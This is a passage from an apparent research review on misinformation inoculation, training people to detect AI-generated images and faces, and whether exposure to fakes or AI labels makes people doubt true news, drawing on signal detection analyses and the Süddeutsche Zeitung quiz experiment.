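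Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay planned a third analysis that might have settled the matter, but they don't appear to have published final results. In December 2024 they registered a plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), to collect raw data from many research groups and estimate d' and c for each experiment. By June 2025 they had 13 experiments, according to their talk *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025). These tested media literacy lessons, warning labels and similar measures, but no inoculation games. Pfänder and Altay concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether interventions help people tell true from false or just make them more skeptical.

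The same talk describes their earlier review of 67 papers, in which people rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. In 203 of the 303, they made more mistakes about true news than about false news. People in these experiments therefore already err slightly towards disbelief, and extra suspicion pushes them further that way.

### Why the answers differ

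The three analyses pooled different studies. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched in March 2022 and included only the two games. Simchon and colleagues also included later experiments and the videos. The network meta-analysis drew mostly on other kinds of intervention, so it provides more evidence about media literacy, with 5,015 people in its main comparison, than about inoculation. Researchers had also begun to add feedback to the games by 2024, and any such experiments in the larger pool would raise the average. The early games may therefore have made people suspicious, and later materials may work better. An average can also hide the earlier shifts toward strictness if people in other experiments didn't change or became more lenient.

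The source of the data also matters, though it can't explain everything. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter on the dispute, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the open data and preregistration behind the 33 experiments but points out that they all came from the proponents' own extended research group. Pooling the experiments wouldn't remove a flaw they shared, so they shouldn't count as 33 independent confirmations. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw and moved towards thinking that inoculation works. But the five papers in the critical reanalysis came from the same group, so the two sides disagree partly about the same people's experiments. The Victoria students, by contrast, collected new data independently.

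The most likely shared flaw is in the test items. Suppose researchers teach people to recognise fearmongering, then write fake headlines full of it and take the true headlines from sober news agencies. People could sort these well by tone alone. Their d' would rise, but outside the laboratory they would still believe a calm lie and doubt an alarming but accurate storm warning. Stafford raises the possibility of fakes with clear but unrealistic signs of being false. The experiments also asked different questions. Some asked how reliable an item was, others how manipulative, and the Victoria teams how true. This adds to the problem, because how manipulative a story is doesn't determine whether it is true.

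*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* suggests that the learning can be narrow. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action. It made no meaningful difference to their judgments of false statements that supported climate action, or of true statements on either side. This is good evidence that this message did not make people generally cynical, but the improvement fell short of a general ability to spot falsehood.

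Finally, the analyses treat ratings differently. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used every point on the seven-point scale as a possible cut-off. The network meta-analysis converted ratings to yes or no, treated midpoint answers as missing, and excluded participants who had missing values, for an overall loss of 27.68%. Pfänder and Altay also planned to drop midpoint answers but keep the people who gave them. If a player rates a true story 5 before the game and 4, the midpoint, after it, the first method counts a loss of belief and the others drop the second answer. "I'm not sure" is a common and often sensible reaction to a doubtful story, so analyses that drop midpoint answers may miss much of what people learn.

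The evidence suggests that inoculation makes people somewhat better at recognising the techniques it teaches, at least when the test items show those techniques clearly. There is weaker evidence that it improves their judgment of news in general, and a game without feedback probably makes them a little more suspicious of everything.

### How quickly the effect fades

Maertens and colleagues found that the written climate message gave readers an advantage over the control group of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, though the support for the last figure is weak. The effect of Bad News on ratings of misleading posts faded faster, falling from 0.78 to 0.24 in nine days, by which time it was no longer statistically significant. The videos could remain effective for a month.

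Because the Bad News test used ratings of misleading content, it can't distinguish lost skill from lost suspicion. If the Victoria results are right and much of the immediate effect is suspicion, then most of what fades in nine days is suspicion too, which is not a real loss.

The abstract of the network meta-analysis reports better discrimination after three to four weeks. Its supplement shows that d', a measure of discrimination, also rose in the control groups, by 0.18 at four weeks, perhaps because taking a test gives people practice. Relative to the control groups, the effect of inoculation was 0.22 lower at four weeks than immediately after the lesson. These data therefore provide little evidence that inoculation has delayed benefits.

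Maertens and colleagues also found that memory of the lesson predicted lasting resistance better than threat and the motivation it creates, which the classical theory emphasises. Motivation played a minor part. Some readers of the climate message received it again after about eight days, as a booster. At 29 days they remembered much more of it than people who had read it once, but they were no more motivated to resist misinformation. Their advantage over the control group was 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for a single reading, though the difference between one and two readings could be due to chance.

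*Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) followed players of the game Bad News in three experiments. Leder and colleagues summarise the result as an effect that fades without regular rehearsal. The players' scores after the game were also twice as spread out as the control group's, which may mean that some players learned a lot and others almost nothing.

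### What a chance encounter leaves out

An obvious AI error resembles one part of inoculation quite well. It is a weakened falsehood and, like the examples in Bad News, is often funny, but it mostly lacks the other parts of inoculation.

Nobody warns the reader before an obvious AI error, although the error itself may make later AI answers seem threatening. A feeling of threat alone protects people poorly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines, making people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. Such a warning is probably the nearest equivalent to seeing a blunder and concluding that "you can't trust anything now".

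Obvious AI errors also usually come without a refutation, so readers learn that an answer is wrong but seldom learn why. Someone who reads that 2027 is not next year can tell that the answer is wrong because they know the date, but knowing the date doesn't help them spot the false statement that Hulk Hogan was alive. A Bad News player, by contrast, learns that a post relies on a conspiracy theory and can look for conspiracy theories elsewhere.

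A player who had mastered all six techniques would still be badly prepared for AI errors, because people use those techniques to persuade or provoke, and an AI can hallucinate without using any of them. The quotation that Perplexity apparently invented for Birmingham City Council came with a link and read like an ordinary council statement, so a player trained to look for outrage and conspiracy would have had little reason to doubt it. An equivalent lesson for AI would have to cover the causes of its errors, such as out-of-date sources or citations that don't contain the claim.

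Sometimes an error comes with an explanation. People who first saw the headless agent from Minneapolis in a fact-checker's article also read that someone had used AI to sharpen the frame and that the original video was genuine. The article gave them both a refutation and a true item, while people who came across the picture in a feed without comment got neither.

The largest gap is in feedback. Leder and colleagues had all their participants play Bad News, then gave half of them an exercise in which they rated headlines, chose which technique, if any, each one used, and then learned whether the headline was real and whether their rating had been right. A week later, in experiments with 191 and 321 people, those who had done the exercise judged both real and false items better than those who had only played the game. In four larger tests inside Bad News and another game, Harmony Square, feedback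 improved discernment mainly because players recognised more of the real news. Those four tests compared players from different periods instead of assigning them at random, and some of the researchers had helped create the games. Still, the result held on signal detection measures, and the feedback removed or even reversed the undue skepticism that critics had found.

Everyday AI use gives people much worse feedback. They see at once that an absurd answer is wrong, but spotting it takes no skill. They mistake subtle errors for correct answers, and they rarely get confirmation that a correct answer is correct, although true items accounted for most of the gain in the four larger tests.

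Of the ingredients researchers have tested, corrective feedback on both true and false items has the best evidence for improving discernment, and remembering the explanation has the best evidence for making resistance last. Threat has the weakest evidence, but it is the ingredient a chance encounter with an AI error is most likely to supply. In the network meta-analysis, paying people without teaching them anything raised d' by 0.20 and left c almost unchanged, so some participants evidently could tell true from false better than they usually bothered to. An embarrassing AI error might also make people try harder. But it gives them a reason only to avoid believing false items, whereas the payments, if they rewarded every correct answer, also gave people a reason to avoid rejecting true ones.

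An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing one group an obvious AI error without explanation and another group the same error with a sentence about its cause. Copilot's answer that named a dead pope would be a suitable example, because outdated information also causes errors that look right. If the explanation matters, the second group should catch more of these plausible errors than the first and accept just as many correct answers.

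Regular blunders could act as boosters if people understood them and saw them often enough, but timing would still be a problem. Even the text and the videos, which include explanations, have shown effects for only about a month, and in the previous section's invented example, the newer system made an obvious error only about every 50 days.

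## Can people be trained to spot AI fakes?

Inoculation games teach players to recognise manipulative writing. The equivalent lesson for AI images is to check hands, teeth, shadows and lettering, where image generators have often gone wrong. Anyone who has noticed a sixth finger in an AI image has had an informal version of this lesson. It should help them spot similar errors, but many newer fakes have no such flaws.

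### What untrained viewers can see

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people one face at a time and asked whether it was real. They used 80 photographs of real faces and 80 faces made by StyleGAN3, an AI face generator. Two groups of ordinary participants spotted 30% and 31% of the AI faces, while super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, spotted 41%.

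The ordinary participants did worse than guessing, so their d' was below zero. They probably noticed a difference between real and AI faces but mixed up which was which. A likely reason, cited by Gray and colleagues, is that AI faces tend towards the average, which makes them seem familiar, and people take familiar faces to be real. This bias is stronger in older adults, according to the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026).

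People are better at spotting AI images when the pictures show more than a face. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested Americans on portraits, everyday scenes and AI images that had gone viral. Those with no training caught 61% of the AI images and accepted 84% of the photographs as real. The researchers also cite work in which people found fake images harder to spot than fake audio or video.

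*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) measured how credible people found an educational film about viruses. In one experiment, 365 American adults saw either the recorded presenter or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The flaws in the deepfakes made the message less credible, although its content was the same and people learned about as much from it. In separate experiments, a ghosting filter, which involves no AI, also lowered credibility. Viewers seem to treat a visible glitch as a reason to doubt the message. This protects them from clumsy fakes, but also makes them doubt true information when the video is flawed. The data are from 2023, and newer synthetic video may have fewer visible glitches.

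Hany Farid, who lectures at Berkeley, has spent years identifying deepfakes for governments, journalists and human rights groups. He has begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile from June. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. Farid told a class that he was still confident in his abilities but that each investigation takes time, while the average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that even an expert with long practice can't always spot a fake at a glance.

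### Five short lessons

Geissler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,200 people to one of five lessons or to none, and analysed results from 1,112 of them. One lesson used only text to describe five kinds of flaw in AI images, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections. Another added an AI image to illustrate each flaw, and a third turned those images into a timed game of finding the flaw. In the fourth, people judged five similar AI images and five photographs and learned after each whether they had been right, but not what the flaws were. The fifth explained how image generators work.

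Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them fake. The researchers later repeated the experiment and analysed data from another 561 people. Each table cell gives the result of the first experiment, then the repeat. The values of d' and c are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

| Lesson | AI images caught | Photographs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61%, 68% | 84%, 83% | 1.28, 1.45 | −0.35, −0.24 |
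| Written tips | 69%, 80% | 83%, 78% | 1.44, 1.59 | −0.23, 0.04 |
| Illustrated tips | 74%, 81% | 80%, 83% | 1.49, 1.84 | −0.09, −0.04 |
| Game | 66%, 78% | 81%, 75% | 1.30, 1.43 | −0.24, 0.05 |
| Practice with feedback | 60%, 69% | 84%, 85% | 1.26, 1.54 | −0.38, −0.27 |
| How generators work | 64%, 72% | 84%, 80% | 1.37, 1.43 | −0.31, −0.14 |

The illustrated tips worked best. In the first experiment, they raised the share of AI images people caught by 13 percentage points, but much of that rise could have come from greater suspicion. If people had become stricter by the same amount with no change in d', their ability to tell AI images from photographs, they would have caught about 71% of the AI images instead of 74%. The repeat is more encouraging, because the tips again raised detection by about 13 points and people accepted as many photographs as before. The game did worse in the repeat,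 where its players caught 9 points more of the fakes but accepted 8 or 9 points fewer of the photographs. They had become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that lessons in spotting AI fakes can improve detection without reducing trust in real images, but their statistics don't establish the claim about trust. They treated a change of up to 5 points as no real change, and nearly all their tests were inconclusive. For the illustrated tips in the first experiment, the plausible effect on photographs ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. Each person judged only five photographs, which makes small losses hard to detect.

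Most of the benefit faded within two weeks. In the first experiment, no group still had a statistically clear advantage. In the repeat, only the group given illustrated tips did, catching 78% of AI images compared with 69% among people who had no lesson. That group also correctly accepted slightly fewer real photographs, 76% against 79%, though this could be chance.

The feedback lesson is the most informative about obvious errors. Its AI images resembled those in the illustrated tips, so both groups saw flawed fakes and knew they were fakes. Only the illustrated tips pointed out the flaws, and only that group improved. This fits the earlier finding that a refutation matters, and it suggests that seeing crude fakes teaches people little unless someone explains the flaw or they work it out themselves. But ten images may be too few to learn from. The feedback that helped players of Bad News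 came after the game had taught them what to look for.

### Lessons about faces

Training on faces has had similarly mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which teaching people about flaws and giving them feedback after every face improved accuracy by about 10%. In another experiment, Bray and colleagues tried three kinds of training. All three trained groups reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 51% for an untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

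In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an online experiment with 184 people, participants who had a short training session were 2.79 points more accurate than the control group. They got better at identifying synthetic faces but worse at identifying real ones. Geissler and colleagues discuss similar work by Chen and colleagues, in which repeated lessons about flaws made people more inclined to call any face synthetic. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because the training included no real faces. Everyday life has the same gap, since people share absurd AI pictures to laugh at them but rarely share an ordinary photograph to point out that it is real.

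Gray and colleagues had better results with a session of about five minutes. They showed people AI faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly, then gave them ten practice faces with feedback. With training, ordinary participants spotted 51% of AI faces instead of 31%, and super-recognizers 64% instead of 41%, according to Particle News' *Five minute training improves detection of AI generated faces study finds*. Greater suspicion alone could explain this rise, but the training also helped in a second test, where people saw a real face and an AI face side by side and had to pick the AI one. Participants had therefore become better at telling the two apart, since being suspicious doesn't help in choosing between them.

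Super-recognizers gained about as much from the training as everyone else. If they had already been looking for faulty teeth and hair, the training should have helped them less, so they were probably using other clues.

### Learning about AI without learning what to look for

Many people hear that AI can make convincing fakes without hearing how to spot them. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that message on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, could produce a fake news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, each with a headline and a picture. Four were genuine, and four were false and made by AI.

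The video about disinformation didn't help people tell genuine news from fake. Average d' was 0.14 in that group and 0.12 in the control group, where guessing would give 0. The scores were this low partly because the researchers had avoided items that were too easy. Viewers called more of both the genuine and the fake news false. Their odds of answering "false" were 16% higher than the control group's, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. Most of those who commented on the video said they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe.

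The evidence for this shift is weaker than it looks because it comes from an analysis that treated each person's eight answers as independent. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one bias score per person, the groups didn't differ significantly. The average score (c) was 0.22 after the disinformation video, 0.19 after the art video and 0.07 with no video, where positive values mean a lean towards "false". The experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show how long any added doubt lasts.

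People who said they already knew about generative AI were less likely to call news false than people who didn't. This may be because familiarity makes people less anxious, or because less anxious people are more willing to try AI. Either way, the finding gives no sign that ordinary experience of AI makes people doubt the news. Later experiments address that question more directly by testing whether warnings make real videos look fake.

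The two experiments also used different questions. Geissler and colleagues asked whether an image was AI-generated, while Tulin and colleagues asked whether the event had happened. Someone who spotted the missing head in the Minneapolis picture could have got the first question right and the second wrong.

### From crude fakes to good ones

None of these experiments settles whether practice on crude fakes helps people spot good ones. Gray and colleagues came closest, since they trained people on visibly flawed faces and tested them on different ones, but all the AI faces came from the same generator. Geissler and colleagues tested people on fakes from several sources, including some that had fooled people online, but they acknowledge that their example images were not fully photorealistic and may have been too obvious. In both studies people could apply what they learned to new pictures,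 but neither team trained people on an old generator's mistakes and then tested them on images from a much better one.

Training people to look for visible flaws is likely to become less useful over time. A software update or a different prompt can remove a misshapen ear or an eye with two pupils, according to Macdonald's *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (2026). In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the psychologist Amy Dawel adds that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. People also miss flaws that are still there. Geissler and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often overlooked physically impossible shadows and only 2% of participants inspected images systematically without being told to, for instance by zooming in.

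Learning to spot flaws in older AI fakes can also give people false reassurance about newer ones. Suppose that half the pictures in a feed are AI-made, that 60% of these have a visible flaw, and that no photograph does. A picture without a flaw then has about a 29% chance of being AI-made, so checking for flaws is useful. If a better generator leaves flaws in only 10% of its pictures, that chance rises to 47%, close to the 50% chance without checking. A malformed hand is still good evidence of a fake, but viewers who learned the rule from older fakes have no easy way to find out that a normal hand is no longer useful evidence of a photograph.

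A different kind of training is meant to avoid this problem. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught 45 people to focus on the overall impression a face makes instead of looking for faults. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. All the participants improved on faces they hadn't trained on, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. Practice alone didn't explain the gains, and an online version also worked.

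If half the test faces were real, accuracy could nearly double only if people started at or below chance. That would fit the idea that people notice how AI faces differ from real ones but misread the difference. It may also explain why so few people could improve so much, since they may have needed only to learn that a pleasant, average face is a sign of a fake.

The new cues may last longer than faults because they come from how generators work. A generator learns patterns shared across millions of pictures, so its faces tend to look typical. But someone can still ask for an asymmetrical, unattractive face, or choose the least typical of a hundred results. At least one cue is already in some doubt, because *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) found that people recognised AI faces *more* accurately than real ones in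 a memory test. The cues also apply only to faces, so they would not have helped anyone judge whether Alex Pretti was holding a phone or a gun.

### Confidence

Most people believe they can spot AI faces, but this confidence is out of date, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). The article describes research with 125 participants. One plausible cause is that people formed their opinion when AI faces were worse. The finding fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since people overestimate their abilities in many areas.

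Geissler and colleagues partly tested this by showing some people flawed fakes and then asking everyone to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. People who had practised with feedback were the most confident, averaging 74, compared with 68 for people who had no lesson. They caught no more fakes, however, and the difference in confidence could be due to chance. Across all participants, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, explaining less than 3% of its variation on either photographs or fakes.

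Training does not have to make people overconfident. In the experiment by Dawel and colleagues, participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after they had learned to judge the whole face. But they had practised on cues that still worked, and practice at spotting six-fingered hands would not have corrected a person's confidence in this way.

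## Does seeing fakes make people doubt what is true?

People who can't tell fake photographs from real ones may end up believing neither. According to this cynicism hypothesis, seeing or hearing about fakes lowers people's belief in all pictures and reports, including accurate ones. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) summarises an economic version of the idea, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara's "Generative AI Paradox". Ferrara argues that once fakes are everywhere and look exactly like the real thing, checking an item costs far more than faking one, so it becomes rational to discount all digital evidence.

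Obvious errors don't fit this argument well. A picture of an agent with no head doesn't look real, and a viewer who notices the fault has checked the picture without extra effort. If such pictures make people cynical, it is probably by reminding them that any picture might be fake.

Truth-default theory explains how a reminder could have this effect. According to the research that Tulin and colleagues review, people usually accept what they are told, and unless prompted, they consider whether it is true less than 10% of the time. Something has to trigger their suspicion, but even a researcher asking whether an event happened may be enough. If so, the control groups in these experiments are already more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed, and the experiments may miss part of the effect of a fake or a warning.

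### Experiments with deepfakes and warnings

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported an experiment in which British participants watched a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The video was more likely to leave people uncertain than to fool them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the video, but they could not control who became uncertain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deepfakes cause uncertainty than that uncertainty lowers trust.

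Two years later, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes. The warnings led people to dismiss real political videos as fake and did not help them identify manipulated ones.

Other measures against misinformation can also make people doubt true information. In 2024, Hoes and colleagues reported experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three measures reduced belief in false claims but also made people more skeptical of true ones. Tulin and colleagues point out that some warnings reduce belief in false news more than in true news. People then get better at telling the two apart, but some still stop believing accurate reports.

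*Generative AI and Disinformation* describes a Dutch experiment with 658 participants, in which people who read an alarmist article about generative AI trusted journalism less overall. They did not seem to see journalists as a solution to the problem of AI fakes. The researchers had expected the article to make readers more uncertain, but it did not. This result supports the cynicism hypothesis, but not Vaccari and Chadwick's proposal that fakes lower trust by making people more uncertain.

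These experiments are good evidence that doubt spreads from fakes to real news, at least just after a warning. The effect can be small, as it was for the video that Tulin and colleagues showed. Warnings probably make people more cynical than obvious errors do, because people who are warned learn that they may not be able to spot a fake, while people who notice an obvious error have just spotted one. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

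### True stories with an AI label

Researchers can also test whether doubts about AI spread to accurate information by showing everyone the same true headline but labeling it as AI-written for only some of them.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of this label on 4,976 people in the US and the UK. The label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect. People assumed that an AI had written the whole headline without human supervision, which helps to explain their caution.

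*Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Longoni and colleagues with a similar result. People were more likely to reject a headline when they believed AI had written it, whether it was true or false. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a stricter cut-off for belief than a better ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

In their own experiment, Toff and Simon showed 1,483 Americans full articles written by a start-up's AI, with or without an AI label. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Readers trusted the labelled articles less but did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The drop in trust came mostly from people who already trusted the news more or knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article listed its sources.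 That is reassuring only if the sources support the article, and poor sourcing was the most common fault in the broadcasters' audit of AI answers.

Labels on images also lower belief. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images that had circulated online. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, while one saying the image was manipulated lowered it by 0.27. Every image was misleading, so the experiments can't show whether people would also doubt a true story with a harmless AI illustration.

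Labels do not always change how persuasive a message is. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment that tested messages about public policies on over 1,500 Americans. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and most participants believed the labels. Perhaps people judge an argument on its merits but have to take a headline on trust.

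In a German experiment, an AI label on a short nutrition text barely changed how people rated it. One likely reason is that only about 42% of those who read the labelled text said it had mentioned a source (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*).

These results suggest that many people discount AI-written news a little without checking whether it is true. The experiments measured doubt about the labelled items rather than about all news, so this isn't generalized cynicism. If unsupervised AI articles contain more errors than human ones, a reader with no other information should believe them slightly less. The discount is a mistake when a person wrote the headline or an editor has checked the AI's work.

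### The quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Most of these experiments recorded what people said just after a warning or a label. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen also recorded what people did over the following months. They worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a respected German newspaper with nearly 300,000 online subscribers, where Hagemeister is a data scientist. Campante, Durante and colleagues (July 2026) presented fuller results under the same title.

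In February and March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email and some website visitors through a pop-up window to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI image. For each pair, they had to say whether AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither. The other half saw the same real photographs, paired with the real photographs that the AI images were based on, and had to say which country each was taken in.

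The fakes were very hard to spot. Readers in the AI group answered 28% of their questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four options and 88% in the other group. More than a third of the AI group got all three questions wrong, and only about 2% got all three right. The AI quiz was therefore close to the opposite of an obvious error, because it showed people that they could not trust their eyes.

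It made them more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. That was only 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, partly because most readers were already near the top. It also lowered their trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, including SZ itself, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid Bild, and TikTok.

Campante and colleagues first summarised the fall in trust as 0.1 standard deviations, while the 2026 presentation gives 0.05. The two figures seem to measure different things. Trust in each outlet fell by about 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, and a combined index of the outlets fell by about 0.09. Both falls are small. Trust in SZ fell by 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which is equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their answer by one step.

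Campante and colleagues found that readers who had taken the AI quiz visited SZ's pages more often, though they might have read less if they had become cynical. The researchers tracked the browsing of about 6,000 readers, who averaged four to five visits a day. Over the three days after the quiz, the AI group made 2.5% more visits than the other group, or roughly one extra visit for every three readers. The gap shrank with time and was no longer statistically significant from the sixth day. Readers made the extra visits on their own initiative rather than through social media links, and they did not read more articles about AI.

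The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 3% of the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the other group. The researchers report this as a 1.1-point rise in retention. About a third fewer people cancelled, but that is a difference of only about 35 subscribers out of some 6,000. The difference is statistically significant, but it could easily be smaller in another experiment.

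About three quarters of the extra visits came from the heaviest readers, who made up roughly a quarter of the people tracked. They averaged more than 11 visits a day and added about one visit every four days, while the lightest readers did not change how often they visited. People who usually read less about politics responded more than those who read a lot.

The AI quiz had a larger effect among people who found it hard, raising their concern by 0.31 points and their daily visits by 0.12. Among the others, it raised concern by only 0.08 points, and the rise of 0.02 visits could be due to chance. The researchers warn that they could not assign difficulty at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that fakes don't worry people much unless they are hard to spot. An obvious error, such as a six-fingered hand, might therefore do little to raise or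 lower people's trust in the news.

### Why readers came back to a paper they trusted less

beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes the economist Campante's initial hunch that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". People may therefore want a trusted newspaper more even as they trust it less.

Campante and colleagues built a simple model of this. Each news outlet sends readers a noisy signal about the world, and readers prefer outlets with less noise. AI fakes add noise Δ to every outlet's signal, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of this out by checking pictures and sources, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

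An invented example shows how trust and demand can then move in opposite directions. Suppose a newspaper's noise is 1 and a social media feed's noise is 4. AI fakes then add 3 to the feed's noise, raising it to 7. If the newspaper has no defence, its noise rises to 4, so the feed is less than twice as noisy and paying for the newspaper makes less sense than before. If the newspaper keeps out 80% of the new noise, its own noise rises only to 1.6, and the feed becomes more than four times as noisy. Readers are then right to trust the newspaper a little less than before and to prefer it more strongly to the feed. The newspaper has to keep out over 75% of the new noise to increase its relative advantage over the feed.

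Under the model, people who can't spot fakes may still respond sensibly to them by switching to a source that has fewer. Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones in any source. In a feed where 20% of items are false, about 10% of what the reader accepts will be false. In a newspaper where 2% of items are false, the figure is under 1%. Switching from the feed to the newspaper therefore removes most of the reader's false beliefs, even though the reader is no better at telling true items from false ones. However, SZ could only track visits to its own pages, so nobody knows whether its readers spent less time on worse sources.

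Other explanations are possible. Readers may have been grateful to SZ for giving them a useful quiz, or may have found the AI quiz more interesting than the geography one. The researchers got the same results after leaving out readers who took other SZ surveys, which makes general enjoyment of quizzes a less likely cause but does not rule out gratitude. People who see the same pictures in a feed, without a newspaper's name attached, might react differently.

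The readers were also unusual. The control group's average trust in SZ was 2.91 out of 3, so almost everyone had a source they trusted and had already paid for. People who trust no outlet have no such source to turn to. Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025) found a less hopeful pattern in *It's All Fake News!*, an experiment with 637 people. Perceptions of misinformation in traditional and social media lowered people's intentions to get news from traditional media, social media and AI. This fits the cynicism hypothesis better. But what people intend to read is weaker evidence than what they do read, and only the SZ experiment recorded that.

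The increased concern about misinformation may not last. In February 2026 the SZ team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect of the treatment on this concern, with an estimate precise enough to rule out a rise as large as the original one. They also found no effect on trust, but that evidence is weaker. Trust in SZ averaged 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no room for a difference, and the estimates for social media platforms were too imprecise to rule out a small fall like the one in 2025.

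A larger follow-up could show whether teaching readers to spot fakes works better than showing them that they can't. Campante and colleagues (2025) registered it as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*. In September 2025 they divided about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three equal groups. One received an article with a quiz on deepfake videos that explained after each question what to look for, another received an ordinary SZ article, and the third received nothing. The experiment has finished, but the team does not appear to have published the results, and the July 2026 presentation does not include them. The registered outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so the results may not show whether readers got better at recognising fakes.

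### What doubt costs when falsehood is rare

Even a small loss of belief in true news can outweigh a large gain in resistance to false news, because people see far more true news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) make this argument in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* They collected studies of how much online misinformation people see in the US and Europe, and took 5% as a reasonable estimate of its share of the news diet. In experiments, people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news.

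They then scored an information environment by the share of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted:

score = 100 × [(1 − m) × R − m × M]

Here m is the share of news that is misinformation, R is the share of reliable news people accept, and M is the share of misinformation they accept. With the figures above, the score is 57 − 1.5 = 55.5. If people accepted no misinformation, the score would rise by only 1.5 points, to 57.

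Acerbi and colleagues report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point, from 60% to 61%, would do as much good as making people completely immune to misinformation. Their formula gives a slightly larger figure, about 1.6 points, but this barely changes the conclusion. If a campaign made people completely immune but lowered their belief in reliable news by 2 points, the formula's score would fall.

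Suppose the cynical reader from the opening section sees 1,000 news items, 50 of them false. If the share of true items the reader accepts falls from 70% to 50%, and the share of false items from 30% to 15%, the reader rejects 190 more true items and about 8 more false ones. That is roughly 25 additional true items rejected for each additional false one.

People can get better at telling true items from false ones and still make more mistakes overall. If a warning lowered acceptance of false items from 30% to 20% and acceptance of true items only from 70% to 67%, d' would rise from 1.05 to about 1.28. But among the same 1,000 items, 50 of them false, the reader would accept 5 fewer false items and reject about 28 more true ones. This matters for the measures that Hoes and colleagues tested, which reduced misperceptions but also somewhat reduced belief in the truth.

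Misinformation could also do most of its harm indirectly, by making people distrust reliable news. Acerbi and colleagues added this effect to their simulation by making people a little less likely to accept reliable news each time they accepted a piece of misinformation. Most of the harm then came from people disbelieving reliable news. This supports the concern about cynicism, though a simulation can't show how strong the effect is in real life.

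### More fakes and unequal harms

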